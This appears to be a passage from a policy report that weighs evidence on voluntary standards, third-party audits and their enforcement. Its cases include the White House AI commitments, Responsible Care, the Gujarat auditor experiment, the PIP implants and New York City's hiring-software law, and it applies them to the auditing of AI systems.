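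Surveys can exaggerate adoption, particularly if a firm that sells compliance services runs them. Suppose a vendor sends a questionnaire to 1,000 companies, 100 of which use the AI RMF. If 60% of the users reply but only 20% of the others do, the vendor hears from 60 users and 180 non-users, and reports that 25% of companies use the framework when only 10% do.

Even a perfect count would not show whether the standards prevent failures. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that many AI policies are so recent that "little evidence exists" on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work.

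A study would have to be large to show that companies that adopt a standard have fewer failures. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious AI failure each year and a standard cuts this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 companies that use the standard and 2,300 that don't for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also need comparable failure records from both groups, which are hard to get because a company that starts using the AI RMF may notice and record failures it used to miss.

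### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

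The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies did well on some questions and very badly on others.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Use a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Cover all the listed risks when red teaming | 2 |
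| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

The low score for red teaming is the result most relevant to safety testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for all the listed risks, which included help with weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society.

These scores could be too low, because a company got no credit for work it kept private, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. There can also be good reasons for secrecy. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was about 17%, but a company that published its security arrangements in full would be helping thieves. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

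Some scores are also too generous. Companies that did not make audio or images got credit for labelling AI-generated audio and images, and all 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium.

The study cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House wanted. They recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies changed.

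### Do better companies join?

The same problem affects studies of standards in general. Suppose warehouses with a safety certificate have four forklift injuries a year per 1,000 workers, and other warehouses have eight. The certificate may have halved the injury rate. But careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate, and their injury rate might have been just as low without one.

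Comparing changes over time helps. If injuries fell from five to four at the certified warehouses and from nine to eight at the others, both groups improved by the same amount, and there is little sign that the certificate made a difference. Even if the certified warehouses improved more, the certificate might not be the reason. A new manager might have bought better forklifts and applied for the certificate in the same year, and the forklifts could have reduced the injuries.

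Voluntary programmes can also attract the worst companies, as happened in the American chemical industry. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, when the industry had a terrible reputation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the codes required companies to have certain processes but let them set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report,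 and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that US law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector in that year.

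In their main analysis, King and Lenox accounted for companies' size and starting emissions and still found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, so they had more cheap fixes still available and should have found it easier to improve.

King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which controls for fixed, unmeasured differences between companies. They found no significant difference between members and non-members, but this test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more fully than other companies. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed that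 improvement.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could have credited Responsible Care with this fall, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown how weak that claim was.

King and Lenox suggest that a dirty company could use its membership as a "smoke screen", because membership made it look like cleaner companies. Similarly, a forklift supplier with a poor camera might gain more than its competitors from saying it follows NIST, as long as buyers cannot compare the cameras' miss rates.

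They contrast Responsible Care with an industry programme for nuclear power stations that the researcher Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. That programme could rely on a federal regulator with the power to shut down a plant. Responsible Care later moved towards outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

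### Outside audits of management systems

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, has the outside audits that Responsible Care originally lacked, but it does not limit how much a factory may pollute. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

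To address differences in who joins, Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's past emissions and regulatory compliance record. They also used a statistical model that estimates the decision to seek certification together with the change in emissions. This is better than a simple comparison, but it can't fully rule out the possibility that a manager replaced equipment and applied for the certificate in the same year.

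The contrast with Responsible Care fits the idea that outside audits make a difference. But the two studies covered different industries and used different methods, so the audits may not explain the different results.

ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, jobs and pay grew faster.

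Matching companies in this way accounts for characteristics that researchers can observe, such as industry and size, but not for a company's private plans. For example, a manufacturer that expects a large new customer might get certified to please that customer and then grow because of the order rather than the certification.

The results on safety were weaker. Injury rates fell slightly at the certified companies, but the total cost of injuries did not. A few serious injuries can account for most of the cost, so the companies may have prevented minor injuries but not the worst ones. Even a small fall in injuries is encouraging because ISO 9001 is not a workplace safety standard, but it is reasonable to expect more from a standard for managing AI risks.

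### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence about auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

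Factories often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them, even though the formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed relevant qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010. Random assignment keeps self-selection from skewing the comparison, because careful factories were equally likely to end up in either group.

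| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The factory | A central fund |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees (about $480) | 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced re-checks of 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

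Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the experiment, they also re-checked a sample of factories audited under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% were over it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

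The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution when the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the usual system. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but was still statistically significant.

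The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories, so a truthful report could have consequences much more serious than embarrassment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when this pay began in the second year. Higher fees alone might have achieved little, because a factory that could still choose its auditor would have looked for a lenient one.

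### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can also fail without falsifying anything. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. It could legally sell them in the EU only after an inspection body had approved its quality system, and it chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland as that body.

In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

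Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. A third asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of an inspection body.

The court ruled that TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read business records. But it had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the legal requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, which could include withdrawing the certificate. In its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court added that inspection bodies exist to protect patients, but it left their liability to national law.

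This rule's weakness is that a body that rarely looks for evidence is unlikely to find any. The EU has since replaced the directive that the court was interpreting. The current medical device regulation requires inspection bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

A forklift supplier could commit a similar fraud with AI by showing its auditors excellent test results for one version of its detection software, then installing a cheaper version in the trucks it sells. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor samples records and might notice that the version numbers did not match. If the supplier falsified those too, somebody would have to test a truck from a customer's warehouse to detect the fraud.

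PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it can't be used to estimate how often certified companies cheat. But it shows that a fraud can continue for years while an inspection body visits regularly and breaks no clear rule about what to inspect.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Companies may not carry out an audit even when the law requires one. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. Employers that use such software must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell job applicants about the software. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1,500.

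The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, while some may not have used software that it covers. Outsiders could not tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). An employer that gets a bad audit result can therefore conclude that the law does not apply to its software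 and publish nothing.

Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit and had found 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report estimated that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used hiring software. The gap overstates how many companies broke the law, because much of this software only tracks applications and the law applies only to jobs connected with New York City.

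The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

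Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells these audits, describe the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found very few problems, but the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. All 32 had published an audit, so they were probably more careful than average. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

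Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. That may have protected some applicants from biased software, but it did not lead to any testing.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. If many more employers publish audits over the next year or two while the law's text stays the same, that would be good evidence that weak enforcement was the main problem.

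### How much of this applies to AI testing?

The Gujarat results should apply best to AI systems that a second laboratory can easily retest. An industry fund could pay laboratories to test forklift cameras, assign the laboratories at random, and have another laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. If the first laboratory reported three misses in 300 trials and the second found 18, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Both laboratories would have to test the same version of the software, because an update between tests could also explain it.

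The Gujarat results are harder to apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because its auditors do not have to produce a measurement that a second auditor could repeat. Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution, so an honest report could reveal a violation. If each factory had set its own limit, as companies do under ISO/IEC 42001, a factory over its limit could have responded to an honest audit by raising the limit.

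Randomly assigning auditors would be difficult for the most capable AI models, because few organisations can evaluate them for dangerous abilities, and those organisations may need months to understand one developer's systems. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most of them could do the same work. Paying evaluators from a central fund would be easier to arrange and could be combined with a rule that the developer cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic had that power over METR's October review.

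The older studies also provide very little evidence about catastrophes. King and Lenox measured routine emissions because serious accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. Even if Responsible Care had halved its members' emissions, that would not have shown that another Bhopal was less likely. Fewer harmful answers from a chatbot would be similarly weak evidence about the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon.

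Researchers could test some of these ideas on AI fairly cheaply. An accreditation body could randomly choose half of the companies applying for a certificate, assign their auditors, pay those auditors from a central fund, and then re-run one safety test at every company in both groups. If false results were as common as they were in Gujarat, and the new system reduced them by as much, about 35 companies in each group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in serious failures would take thousands of companies, because serious failures would be much rarer than false results.
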